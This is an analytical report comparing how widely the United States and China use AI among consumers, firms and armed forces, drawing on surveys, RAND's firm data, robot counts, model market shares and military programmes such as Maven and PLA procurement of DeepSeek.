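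The number of tokens that models process is a poor measure of how many people use AI. TechNode's *China reports surge in token consumption as AI applications expand* (2025) gives an official count of more than 30 trillion tokens a day in China by the end of June 2025, up from 100 billion at the start of 2024. Divided among roughly 500 million users, that is about 60,000 tokens per person per day. People don't read or write that much in ordinary chats, so most of the tokens must come from other uses, such as company software that sends requests automatically. A country can process more tokens because its firms have automated more work, even if its people use chatbots no more than before.

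### How far behind in use?

The backward lag used for models can also measure how far one country trails another in using a technology. The economists Diego Comin, Bart Hobijn and Emilie Rovito call this a usage lag, meaning how long ago the leading country had the level of use that the follower has now.

For example, the United States had slightly higher AI use than South Korea in the first half of 2025 but has since fallen behind. American use reached 33.0% in the second quarter of 2026. South Korean use rose from 30.7% in the second half of 2025 to 37.1% in the first quarter of 2026. If use grew steadily and each figure describes the end of its period, South Korea passed 33.0% around the start of February 2026, so the United States was about five months behind at the end of June.

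Microsoft's series is too short for countries that are further apart. It divides the world into the Global North, broadly the richer countries, and the Global South.

| | Global North | Global South | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 points |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points |

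The South's latest share, 16.2%, is still below the North's first recorded share, 22.9%. The North must have passed 16.2% before the series began, so the data show only that the South is at least about a year behind. This minimum will grow by three months with each quarterly edition until the South reaches 22.9%, even if the true lag stays the same.

The lag also can't be much more than three and a half years, because few people anywhere used generative AI before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The North gained 5.9 points in about a year, and at that rate the 12.6-point gap amounts to a lag of a little over two years. This is a rough estimate, because use in the North may have grown faster or slower before 2025.

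The divide between North and South has widened in percentage points, as Microsoft says, but has hardly changed in proportion. Use grew by 26% in the North and 24% in the South over the period, and the North's share has stayed at about 1.8 times the South's.

Much of the gap comes from differences in basic access and skills. According to Microsoft's figures for early 2026, 70.1% of people in the North have basic digital skills, compared with 48.2% in the South. The number of AI users equals 39% of the number of people with those skills in the North and 32% in the South, so by this measure use is only about 1.2 times as high in the North.

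China's lag behind the United States in AI use is even less certain. In the St. Louis survey, American use had risen by roughly ten points in a year, so it was about 45% in late 2024. Comparing that figure directly with China's 42.8% in December 2025 implies a lag of slightly more than a year. But if most Chinese users are of working age, the share of working-age Chinese people who use AI could already match the American share, and there would be no lag.

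## Which country leads in business and industrial use of AI?

China is far ahead in factory robots, and American companies earn far more from selling AI. It is unclear which country's firms use AI more. In *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, CSIS, an American think tank, finds that surveys contradict one another and doubts that China has the lead in applications that many people credit it with.

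### What RAND found in 1,181 firms

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from *AI Development in the United States and China*, published on 17 August 2026 by RAND, another American think tank. It compares 743 American firms with 438 Chinese ones to test two worries in Washington. One is that American developers have bet too heavily on transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all language models. The other is that China is ahead in embodied AI, meaning AI that controls robots, vehicles and other machines.

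RAND didn't send the firms any questions, although Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, calls the study a survey. According to Huxiu's *美智库* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report, RAND collected 26,629 candidates from career profiles, scientific papers, patents and lists of AI companies. It kept only profit-making firms that build their own AI and left out those that only use or install other companies' systems. AI agents then searched the web and filled in each firm's details.

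A steelworks that buys all its AI from suppliers is therefore missing from the data, however much AI it uses. RAND's percentages show what each country's AI developers work on. The firm counts in this table are those percentages multiplied by 743 and 438.

| | American firms | Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Sell software only | 61% (453) | 26% (114) |
| Manufacturing | 15% (111) | 30% (131) |
| Transport | 15% (111) | 26% (114) |
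| Energy | 6% (45) | 12% (53) |
| Self-driving vehicles | 7% (52) | 14% (61) |
| Ground robots | 16% (119) | 24% (105) |
| Humanoid robots | 2% (15) | 12% (53) |
| Healthcare and life sciences | 28% (208) | 17% (74) |
| Scientific research | 10% (74) | 5% (22) |
| Cybersecurity | 7% (52) | 3% (13) |

China is far ahead in industry by percentage, but the two countries are much closer in number of firms. China has twice the American share in manufacturing but only about 20 more firms, and the two countries are level in transport. The United States has slightly more firms that make ground robots. Humanoid robots are the only industrial category in which China has several times as many firms. In healthcare, research and cybersecurity, the United States is well ahead by either measure.

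RAND probably missed more Chinese firms than American ones. Huxiu's *美国兰德智库扒完1181家中美AI公司，发现真正的中美AI差异* (2026), a second summary, says RAND relied mainly on English-language sources, and that much Chinese AI development happens inside state companies, banks, and power grid and telecom operators that publish little about it. It also says more than 140 Chinese companies make humanoid robots, while RAND's data include only about 53. Some of the missing companies may not build their own AI, but the difference suggests that China's numbers in industry are higher than the table shows.

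RAND's checks on its AI agents were also limited. People reviewed 25 of the 1,181 firms, and RAND kept only the variables on which the agents and the reviewers agreed more than 90% of the time. Agreement on 23 of the 25 firms would pass that test, but with a sample this small, the true agreement rate could be as low as 74%.

RAND identified transformers at 28% of American firms and 27% of Chinese ones, so Chinese firms don't seem to favor a different technology. This evidence is weak because RAND couldn't identify the type of model at 56% of the American firms and 68% of the Chinese ones.

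The best evidence of AI use in RAND's data is the share of developers that build AI only or mainly for their own organisation, which is 16% in China and 10% in the United States. More than half of the Chinese developers belong to a larger group with other main businesses, such as a car maker or an electricity company, compared with 29% of American developers. AI built inside a car maker has a good chance of being used in its factories. But the percentages again come to about 70 firms in each country.

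### What counts as using AI

Surveys of ordinary firms come closer to measuring use, but their results depend heavily on how the question is worded. The main official source in the United States is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Until late 2025, it asked whether a firm had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". The bureau then changed this to "in any of its business functions", so a factory that used AI only for advertising or accounts would also count.

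The measured rate jumped from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) reports a 159% rise in manufacturing. Hardly any of the increase can be real growth, because the two questions were asked only weeks apart.

Five figures from the same few months show how far apart reasonable measures can be.

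| What the figure measures in the United States | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI to produce goods or services | about 10% | autumn 2025 |
| Firms that use AI in any business function | 18% | end of 2025 |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% | November 2025 |
| Workers whose firm uses AI, according to senior executives | 78% | November 2025 |

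Weighting by employees matters because most firms are tiny but most people work for large ones. In the United States, firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of firms and employ 56% of workers. If one company with 910 employees uses AI and nine companies with ten employees each don't, only 10% of the firms use AI, but 91% of the employees work for a firm that does.

Allen thinks the executives' figure is so much higher than the Census Bureau's mainly because of differences in who answers and what they represent, including this weighting. But when Bonney and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of weighting to the Census Bureau's survey in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, its figure rose only from 18% to 32%, less than a quarter of the way to the executives' 78%. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from what people count as AI use, and from executives who feel pressure to report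 it.

The wording of survey questions can also change which country comes first. American workers are more likely than European workers to use AI in their jobs, yet surveys of firms had put Europe ahead. The St. Louis Fed attributes most of this contradiction to differences between the survey questions. The European survey lists eight AI technologies and asks whether a firm uses any of them for any purpose, while the American survey at the time asked only about use in production. When only use in production is counted, American firms were ahead in early 2025, with 7% using AI compared with an EU average of about 4%.

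The American rate has kept rising under the new question. It reached 24.6% between 21 September and 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) used the six latest surveys to calculate a rate of 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees. Later results may not be comparable because an executive order led the Census Bureau to change its wording. Since 19 October, it has asked firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI.

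### Surveys of Chinese firms

The Chinese figures in the news are much higher, but they come mostly from consultancies and recruiters. Xinhua's *Chinese enterprises embrace AI to reshape workplace* (2026) cites a KPMG survey in which 81% of Chinese enterprises had deployed AI agents in their technology departments, compared with 69% worldwide. That 81% is not comparable with the Census Bureau's 24.6%, because KPMG asked only about the department most likely to use AI, while the Census Bureau's sample includes many restaurants, builders and shops with fewer than five employees.

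China's 81% is unremarkable, because surveys of executives in other countries that count any use of AI also produce high figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, which covered 97 countries, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation used AI regularly (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*).

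Worker surveys allow a slightly better comparison. In a late 2026 survey by the recruitment platform Zhaopin, Peking University and others, 97.5% of Chinese professionals used AI tools at least once a week, up from 78.2% in 2025. In November 2025, 35.2% of American workers had used generative AI for their job in the past week. Daily use in 2025 was 31.5% in the Chinese survey and 12% in the American one.

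The American survey covers the whole workforce, including cleaners, drivers and nurses, while the Chinese one covers professionals who use a recruitment website and may be unusually comfortable with technology. Among Americans in finance and professional services, 62–63% used generative AI at work. Differences between the samples could explain the remaining gap with the Chinese figure of 78%. A Chinese lead among office workers is plausible, but these surveys can't establish it.

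In a July 2024 survey, the software company SAS and Coleman Parkes Research asked organisations in China and the United States the same questions. They found that 83% of Chinese organisations used generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones. But the United States led in full implementation, by 24% to 19%. These results may not hold beyond the organisations surveyed, and they are more than two years old.

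Using AI doesn't necessarily improve a business. Yicai Global's *Half of Chinese Firms’ Actual Returns on Using AI Are Below Expectations* (2026) reports that almost half of 205 executives surveyed in China were disappointed with the returns. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, nine in ten executives said AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, counting those who didn't use it at all.

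### Robots, driverless taxis and factories

Robots are the strongest part of the case for China. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade association, counted 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024, 54% of the world's total. The United States installed about 34,000. But China has several times as many factory workers, so the difference per worker is much smaller.

Most of these machines are ordinary automation. A typical industrial robot welds or lifts by repeating programmed movements, and it fails if a part is in the wrong place. Recent AI could let a robot recognise an unfamiliar object, plan how to pick it up and try again after dropping it. The federation's totals include both kinds of robot, so they show that China leads in automation but not how many Chinese factories use recent AI.

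Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, describe humanoid robots from the Chinese company UBTech that lifted boxes, assembled parts and checked quality at a factory of the electric car maker Zeekr in March 2025. The robots ran on a model based on DeepSeek R1, which shows that a Chinese language model can help run machines in a real factory. However, a small team of robots at one plant may be closer to a trial than to routine production.

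CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the software, hardware and data robots need to navigate changing surroundings don't yet exist at scale. China's large number of humanoid robot makers is poor evidence of industrial use. Huxiu counts more than 330 humanoid robot models on offer there, but a company can launch a model without selling many.

Driverless taxis are a better test, since a car can't drive through a city by repeating programmed movements. The largest operator in late 2025 was Waymo, an American sister company of Google, which was reportedly providing about 450,000 paid rides a week in December. Baidu, its largest Chinese competitor, reported more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week at the end of October. Other Chinese companies, including Pony.ai and WeRide, narrowed the gap between the countries somewhat. All of these services were growing fast,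 so the order could have changed since.

China's lead is therefore clearest in factory robots, which mostly don't use recent AI. That lead is little evidence of how much China's industry uses recent AI now, but it matters for the future. Factories with many robots already have the sensors, maintenance staff and suppliers that smarter robots would need, and they can collect data on real tasks. If robots controlled by recent AI become reliable, Chinese factories could probably install them sooner than factories elsewhere.

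### The "AI Plus" policy

In testimony to the US Congress, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI to boost many industries and services, and are not aiming at artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do anything a person can (Chan, 2026). He named "AI Plus" as one of the national programmes for pursuing this goal.

China's cabinet, the State Council, set out its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025. The plan covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. It calls for the penetration rate of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

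Those targets are hard to check because the plan doesn't define the rate. If a phone with a built-in assistant counts as a smart device, China could pass 70% without changing how its factories work. The target would be extremely ambitious if it required 70% of firms to use agents in their main business.

There is little evidence of what "AI Plus" has achieved. The rise in weekly use among Chinese professionals came after the policy began, but use has grown quickly in other countries too, and a survey without a comparison group can't show how much of the rise the policy caused. Chinese AI developers certainly focused on industry before the policy. Half of the Chinese firms in RAND's data were in business by about 2014, and RAND collected the data in January and February 2026, only five or six months after the State Council published the plan.

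Huxiu explains that focus more convincingly, arguing that developers go where AI can save the most money. An hour of a doctor's or security analyst's time is expensive in the United States, while China has vast production lines, vehicle fleets and power grids to make more efficient. Government orders and funding can strengthen this tendency even if they did not create it.

### Whose models firms run

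A country's firms may use AI that another country built. RAND examined this with data from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers use about 300 models through one account and publishes how many tokens each model processes. In late 2024, American models handled 85–90% of the tokens processed by the seven most popular models, and Chinese models handled almost none. By April 2026, American and Chinese models handled about equal shares.

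Many of OpenRouter's customers are technically skilled developers who watch their costs, while large companies usually buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider. RAND doesn't know what share of the world's AI traffic OpenRouter carries. The OpenRouter figures are good evidence that cost-conscious developers have moved towards Chinese models, but poor evidence about firms in general.

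Website visits give a very different picture. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), another RAND study, examined worldwide traffic to language model websites and found that American models received about 93% of visits in August 2025. Huxiu says the study found that China's share rose from about 3% to 13%. The 13% must describe a different month or a different way of counting, because models from all other countries together received only about 7% of visits that August. Website visits come mostly from individual users and leave out companies that build a model into their own software.

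Companies that run open-weight models themselves usually download them, often from Hugging Face, an American website where developers share models. CAISI found in September 2025 that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January. Longpre and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that Chinese models accounted for 17.1% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than the 15.8% for American models.

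*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, reports that Alibaba's Qwen models form the largest family on the site, with more than 100,000 derivatives (models made by modifying another model). Luong describes a loop in which wide use leads to more improvements, which then attract more users.

Download counts can overstate or understate use. A student may download a model and try it only once, and an automated system may download the same file every day. But a bank may download a model once and use it to answer millions of customers, and only the bank would know how much it uses the model.

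### American firms with Chinese models

Some of these users are large American companies. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on why American firms adopt Chinese models. The committees requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They found that firms choose Chinese models for their price, the freedom to modify them and performance close to that of the best American models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

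The report doesn't establish how common this is. Three well-known technology companies can't represent American firms in general. The committees concluded that Chinese models are already widely used across the American economy, but that much of this use is hard to track. A company may modify and rename a model, so that its customers don't know where it came from.

An American firm that runs a Chinese model adds to both American use of AI and Chinese influence. The money the firm spends on running the model may go to a third country.

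| Example | Whose use of AI rises | Whose model gains a user | Who gets paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American firm runs a downloaded Qwen model in Amazon's cloud | United States | China | Amazon |
| An American firm pays for DeepSeek's API | United States | China | DeepSeek |
| A Brazilian firm pays for Anthropic's API | Brazil | United States | Anthropic |

The chairs argue that a model carries its developers' priorities and assumptions into the company that uses it. They compare Chinese models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American telecom carriers bought because it was cheap. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. They think a model would be even harder to remove, because people can copy it and build it into other products.

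The comparison is weaker for dependence than for hidden faults. A firm that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if the developer or the Chinese government objects. American companies that sell access through an API can withdraw it, and in June 2026 the US government barred foreign customers from Claude Fable 5. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, recommends using such leverage by making access to American technology depend on US security interests.

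Chinese developers have leverage mainly through their future models. According to the chairs, new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. A firm that lost access to new models could keep using its old one, which would fall further behind each month, or spend months switching to another. Daniels and Dohmen (2026), in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, want the United States to support its own open models so that firms have an alternative.

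### Revenue and cloud spending

The case for an American lead is strongest when measured by revenue. The Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax published their accounts before selling shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. In 2024, Z.ai's revenue was about $43 million and MiniMax's was $30.5 million. OpenAI reportedly took in $3.7 billion that year, about 50 times as much as the two together. All three have grown quickly since, and this comparison leaves out larger Chinese companies such as Alibaba.

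Low prices partly explain why Chinese models' share of spending is smaller than their share of use. RAND found that Chinese models cost between a fifth and a quarter as much as American models with similar test scores. On OpenRouter in April 2026, the two countries' models processed the same number of tokens. With equal use, Chinese models would receive 20% of the combined spending if they cost a quarter as much as American ones, and 17% if they cost a fifth as much.

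The gap is smaller in a broader estimate by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. It gives the United States 18.5% of the global AI market and China 10.6%, according to Yicai Global's *Almost One Sixth of World's AI Firms Are Chinese, Report Says*, which makes the American share about 1.7 times as large. These figures depend on what the institute includes in the AI market, which could be much more than payments for language models.

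American companies also dominate cloud computing, through which many firms run AI. The research company Canalys estimated that customers worldwide spent $90.9 billion on cloud infrastructure in the first quarter of 2025, about 65% of it with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Customers in mainland China spent $11.6 billion, or 13% of the worldwide total. These figures include spending on ordinary websites and data storage as well as AI.

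Revenue is a good measure of which country's companies profit from AI and can fund the next generation of models from sales, but it is a poor measure of how much a country uses AI. A Chinese electricity company that builds AI for its own grid may sell none of it, and a factory that runs a free model on its own computers pays the developer nothing. Some of Amazon's cloud revenue also comes from customers who run Chinese models.

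Chinese developers may raise their low prices. The House Homeland Security Committee says they are making heavy losses, supported by state investment funds and subsidised computing power, and have begun trying to earn more from users. Higher prices would raise China's share of revenue if customers stayed, but would also weaken the main reason many American firms chose Chinese models.

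## Which country is ahead in military use of AI?

The United States is ahead in every kind of military AI use that outsiders can document, and it has relied on its largest system in a major war. Nobody outside the two governments can say how far ahead of China it is. American officials announce how many people use their systems, while the main public evidence about China is a record of what its forces have asked companies to supply. Israel, Ukraine and Russia have also used AI in long wars, although none of them has a frontier model.

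### What outsiders can see

Armed forces keep most of the relevant evidence secret. Five kinds reach the public, and each can mislead.

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets | What a government plans to spend | The money may go unspent or pay for something that fails |
| Procurement notices | What a unit wants, or who won the contract | The product may not work, or troops may not use it |
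| Exercises | That a system works in prepared conditions | Nobody is jamming the radios or shooting back in earnest |
| Official statements | What officials are willing to claim | Officials choose the figures and rarely define them |
| Combat use | That troops depend on a system under pressure | The effect of the AI is hard to separate from that of everything else |

A tender, which is a public request for bids, shows that a military intends to buy a system, and a contract shows that it has agreed to buy one, but neither shows that the system works. Suppose half of all tenders lead to a contract, half of those contracts produce a working system, and troops routinely use half of the working systems. Then 100 tenders result in about 12 systems in use, and an analyst who counted tenders would overstate adoption eightfold. Counting tenders can also understate adoption, because secret programmes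 may never appear in a public tender.

The Pentagon, the US defence department, asked Congress for $2.3 billion for 2027 to pay for its main AI platform and a related system, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Congress could approve a different amount, and the figure doesn't show how much would go to each system.

### American systems in service

The platform is the Maven Smart System, built by the American software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to analyse drone video with AI. Maven puts satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map and helps military staff identify and choose targets. The US military uses it in all its combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in each part of the world, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on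 Maven* (2026).

In May 2025, Vincent (2025) reported an official count of more than 20,000 active users of the Maven Smart System. By September 2026, the number had passed 100,000, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). A fivefold increase in 16 months means the number doubled about every seven months, a little slower than the six months Palantir claims. The estimate is rough because both counts are minimums and may define a user differently.

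The count is also becoming a poorer measure of combat use. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) describes the system's spread to logistics and budgeting, and an accountant who opens it counts as much as an intelligence analyst. The Marine Corps widened access further on 1 October, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026), but having an account doesn't mean using Maven regularly.

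Far more people use GenAI.mil, a website the Pentagon launched in December 2025 to give its staff commercial chatbots for office work. It began with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026.

Published counts of GenAI.mil users conflict. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) described the platform as "used by 3 million civilian and military personnel", which is roughly the Pentagon's entire workforce. In June, DefenseScoop (2026) reported 1.5 million users, citing the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* gave the same figure as the number of daily users.

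The reported total then hardly changed, from almost 1.7 million in early July, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026), to the 1.7 million that officials were still giving in late September. That same week, another senior official gave a figure of more than 2 million users in a single week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). One week's users can't outnumber everyone who has ever used the platform, so either the 1.7 million was out of date or the officials were counting different things.

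About 500,000 people in the Pentagon's workforce use generative AI nearly every day, according to a Pentagon official's estimate in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). That is one in six of the workforce, somewhat higher than the 12% of American workers who used it daily for their jobs in 2025. The Pentagon has therefore adopted chatbots about as readily as a large company might. The estimate is of little help in judging how much the military uses AI in combat, because GenAI.mil runs on an unclassified network and people use it largely for paperwork.

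### The war in Iran

The strongest evidence of military use comes from the American air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Maven had already been in use for years, including during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021 and in American support for Ukraine in 2022, according to Tom's Hardware.

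CSIS writes that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. According to Vision of Humanity, the total was more than 13,000 by 9 April, so the average after the first day was about 300 a day. Planners had presumably prepared much of the first day's list in advance. The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range, so the tenfold increase can't be credited to software alone.

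CSIS quotes an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Even if the saving in a war were only a tenth as large, ten people would do the work of 100. But the soldiers in the exercises did not face a real enemy, and the comparison leaves out the engineers who built and maintain the software.

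Official statements about the war are vague. According to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, the admiral in charge of the campaign credited "advanced AI tools" with turning hours or days of work into seconds, but named no system. He said humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. News reports identified one of the tools as Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven. The Decoder called this the first large-scale use of advanced generative AI in combat, but it is unclear what Claude contributed.

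The US military may not know which of its strikes used AI. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths, asked about an American strike in Iraq in February 2024 that killed a 20-year-old student. A spokesperson replied that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes. Without records of which strikes used AI, nobody can test whether AI-assisted strikes hit the wrong people more or less often than others.

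A count of targets doesn't measure accuracy. Klare reports that a bomb hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab on the first day of the war and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. US officials told the New York Times that an investigation had found the United States responsible. Although the Iran campaign is good evidence that American forces depend on Maven, it is therefore poor evidence of how well they fight with it.

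### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

When the war began, the Pentagon was trying to get rid of Claude. Anthropic had been the first frontier developer to put a model on classified networks, and Claude provided all of Maven's language features. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require contracts to allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the account in the court's later opinion.

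President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Hours later, US forces used it in the first strikes on Iran. Claude was so deeply built into the Pentagon's systems that replacing it would take months, according to *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026).

On 3 March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its products removed within 180 days. In mid-July, the Air Force told major contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their weapons and control software by 1 September. Within a month, the contractors were told they could ignore the instruction for now, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). Meanwhile, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, kept using Anthropic's Mythos model to find weaknesses in the Pentagon's own networks.

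The courts have not settled the matter. The Pentagon made its designations under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely.

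For much of 2026, then, the military of the country with the best model could not freely use it. The loss in general capability was small. On Epoch AI's September scores, Claude Fable 5 led OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by less than 2.5 points, which is about two months of progress at the usual rate. The loss was probably larger in cybersecurity, where the National Security Agency fought to keep Mythos.

Switching to another model was the bigger problem. The Pentagon has since reached agreements with OpenAI, Google and SpaceX for classified networks, but according to CSIS, Michael said that he couldn't easily turn on other models there because connecting each one takes so much work. A Pentagon official later said that the department had integrated a version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release. Both statements can be true if the official was describing a network that already ran an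 earlier version of Gemini.

A Chinese developer would find it much harder to withhold a model in this way, since most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

### What China has asked companies to build

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, publishes many of its requests for bids, partly to reach companies that have never worked for it. The most detailed study of these documents, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), covers more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. The CSET researchers selected the documents using keywords and a language model, then read a large subset themselves.

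Probasco and colleagues found requests in every area they looked at, including translation, tools for making and detecting deepfakes, defence of computer networks, and software to help commanders make decisions. Many requests were for better ways to detect American ships and submarines. The researchers think the PLA is especially keen on decision software because its leaders don't fully trust their officers' judgement.

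Most of the requests had small budgets, and none was for a major weapons system. Many suppliers had only three to six months to deliver. Probasco and colleagues therefore read many of the requests as trials or prototypes, and they say the documents don't show whether any of the products worked or entered service. Other researchers can't easily check the study because the original documents are no longer online.

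The total of 9,000 also depends on a broad definition. It includes virtual reality, data collection and hardware that might run AI. Other studies have counted much less:

- CSET found 343 AI-related equipment contracts among more than 66,000 procurement records in an earlier study, *Harnessed Lightning*.
- Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) flagged 1,617 tenders among more than 850,000 records since 2020, using Chinese keywords for "smart" and "intelligence".

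AI's share of the records is about 0.5% in the first study and 0.2% in the second. The two studies searched different records in different ways, so the lower share isn't evidence that the PLA lost interest in AI, and the rise from 343 to 9,000 doesn't measure growth.

Contracts are firmer evidence than requests. In a 2025 study of 2,857 AI-related contract awards, CSET found that companies reporting no state ownership won 764, more than either of the other two groups of suppliers, although it still describes state-owned companies as leading the field. So China's commercial AI industry sells to its armed forces. Reuters looked at similar records but could not establish whether all the products had been built, according to The Jerusalem Post.

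### DeepSeek in the Chinese forces

There is strong evidence that the PLA wants Chinese open-weight models. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of procurement documents within six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek. Reuters saw a dozen such tenders in 2025 and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*. These numbers are small for a procurement site that posts around 25,000 notices a day (Cheung and Lau, 2025), but many units may use a free model without publishing a tender.

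Some PLA requests resemble what Americans do with GenAI.mil. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a unit that asked in August 2025 for a DeepSeek system to translate, answer questions and draft documents, as well as analyse flight paths and compare images. Other requests concern cyber training and the control of groups of unmanned vehicles. The paper concludes that the PLA is actively adopting commercial language models, but says its documents don't allow comprehensive claims about adoption.

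The PLA may not use the best Chinese model available. In May 2025, one of its laboratories asked for 16 advanced Nvidia chips to do research with DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B. These models have 70 billion and 32 billion parameters, while DeepSeek's full R1 model has 671 billion. China's lag on the ECI is calculated from its best model, so it would understate how far behind this laboratory's models were.

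Chinese military writers have doubts of their own. Cheung and Lau summarise several:

- R1 is too large to run on small autonomous vehicles.
- The V3 model sometimes gives unstable or overly aggressive tactical advice.
- Response times vary, and results are hard to reproduce when the network is under stress.
- Tests have used samples too small to support firm conclusions.
- Open-source code might expose the forces to manipulation or leaks.

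Cheung and Lau report that the writers consider V3 the more compact of the two models. But DeepSeek published V3 and R1 at the same size, so the writers may have tested a reduced version. The other complaints are ordinary problems of moving software from a demonstration to the field, which suggests that much of the PLA's work with DeepSeek was experimental in 2025. Still, supporters inside the PLA value DeepSeek because it runs on Chinese chips and needs less computing power than comparable American models.

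### Ukraine, Russia and Israel

Military use of AI depends only loosely on frontier models, as three countries with recent experience of war show. Israel's best model was almost a year behind GPT-5 in Microsoft's 2025 ranking, and Ukraine and Russia had no models in the top 200. Yet Probasco and colleagues list Israel's Lavender and Gospel and Ukraine's Delta alongside Maven as AI-enabled decision software. Lavender and Gospel suggest people and buildings to attack, while Delta combines reports from drones, satellites and troops on a shared map. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, counts Russia and Ukraine among the countries where AI has become integral to modernising targeting.

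Small specialised models can matter more in such wars than general ones, partly because they need less memory. At one byte per parameter, R1's 671 billion parameters need 671 gigabytes of memory, which requires a rack of expensive chips. A model that only recognises vehicles in video might have 50 million parameters and need 50 megabytes, so it can run on a cheap computer on a drone.

Both sides in Ukraine jam radio links heavily, so a drone that sends its video to a large model in a data centre can lose its connection. A model on board keeps working when the link fails, and it avoids the delay of using a distant server. A low score on general benchmarks doesn't matter, because the drone's model doesn't need to write code or answer chemistry questions.

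Specialised models also depend on data that frontier developers don't have. Ukraine has years of video from the front, which its engineers can use to train models and check their output against what happened. A country at peace can't easily collect such data, even if it has the best chatbots.

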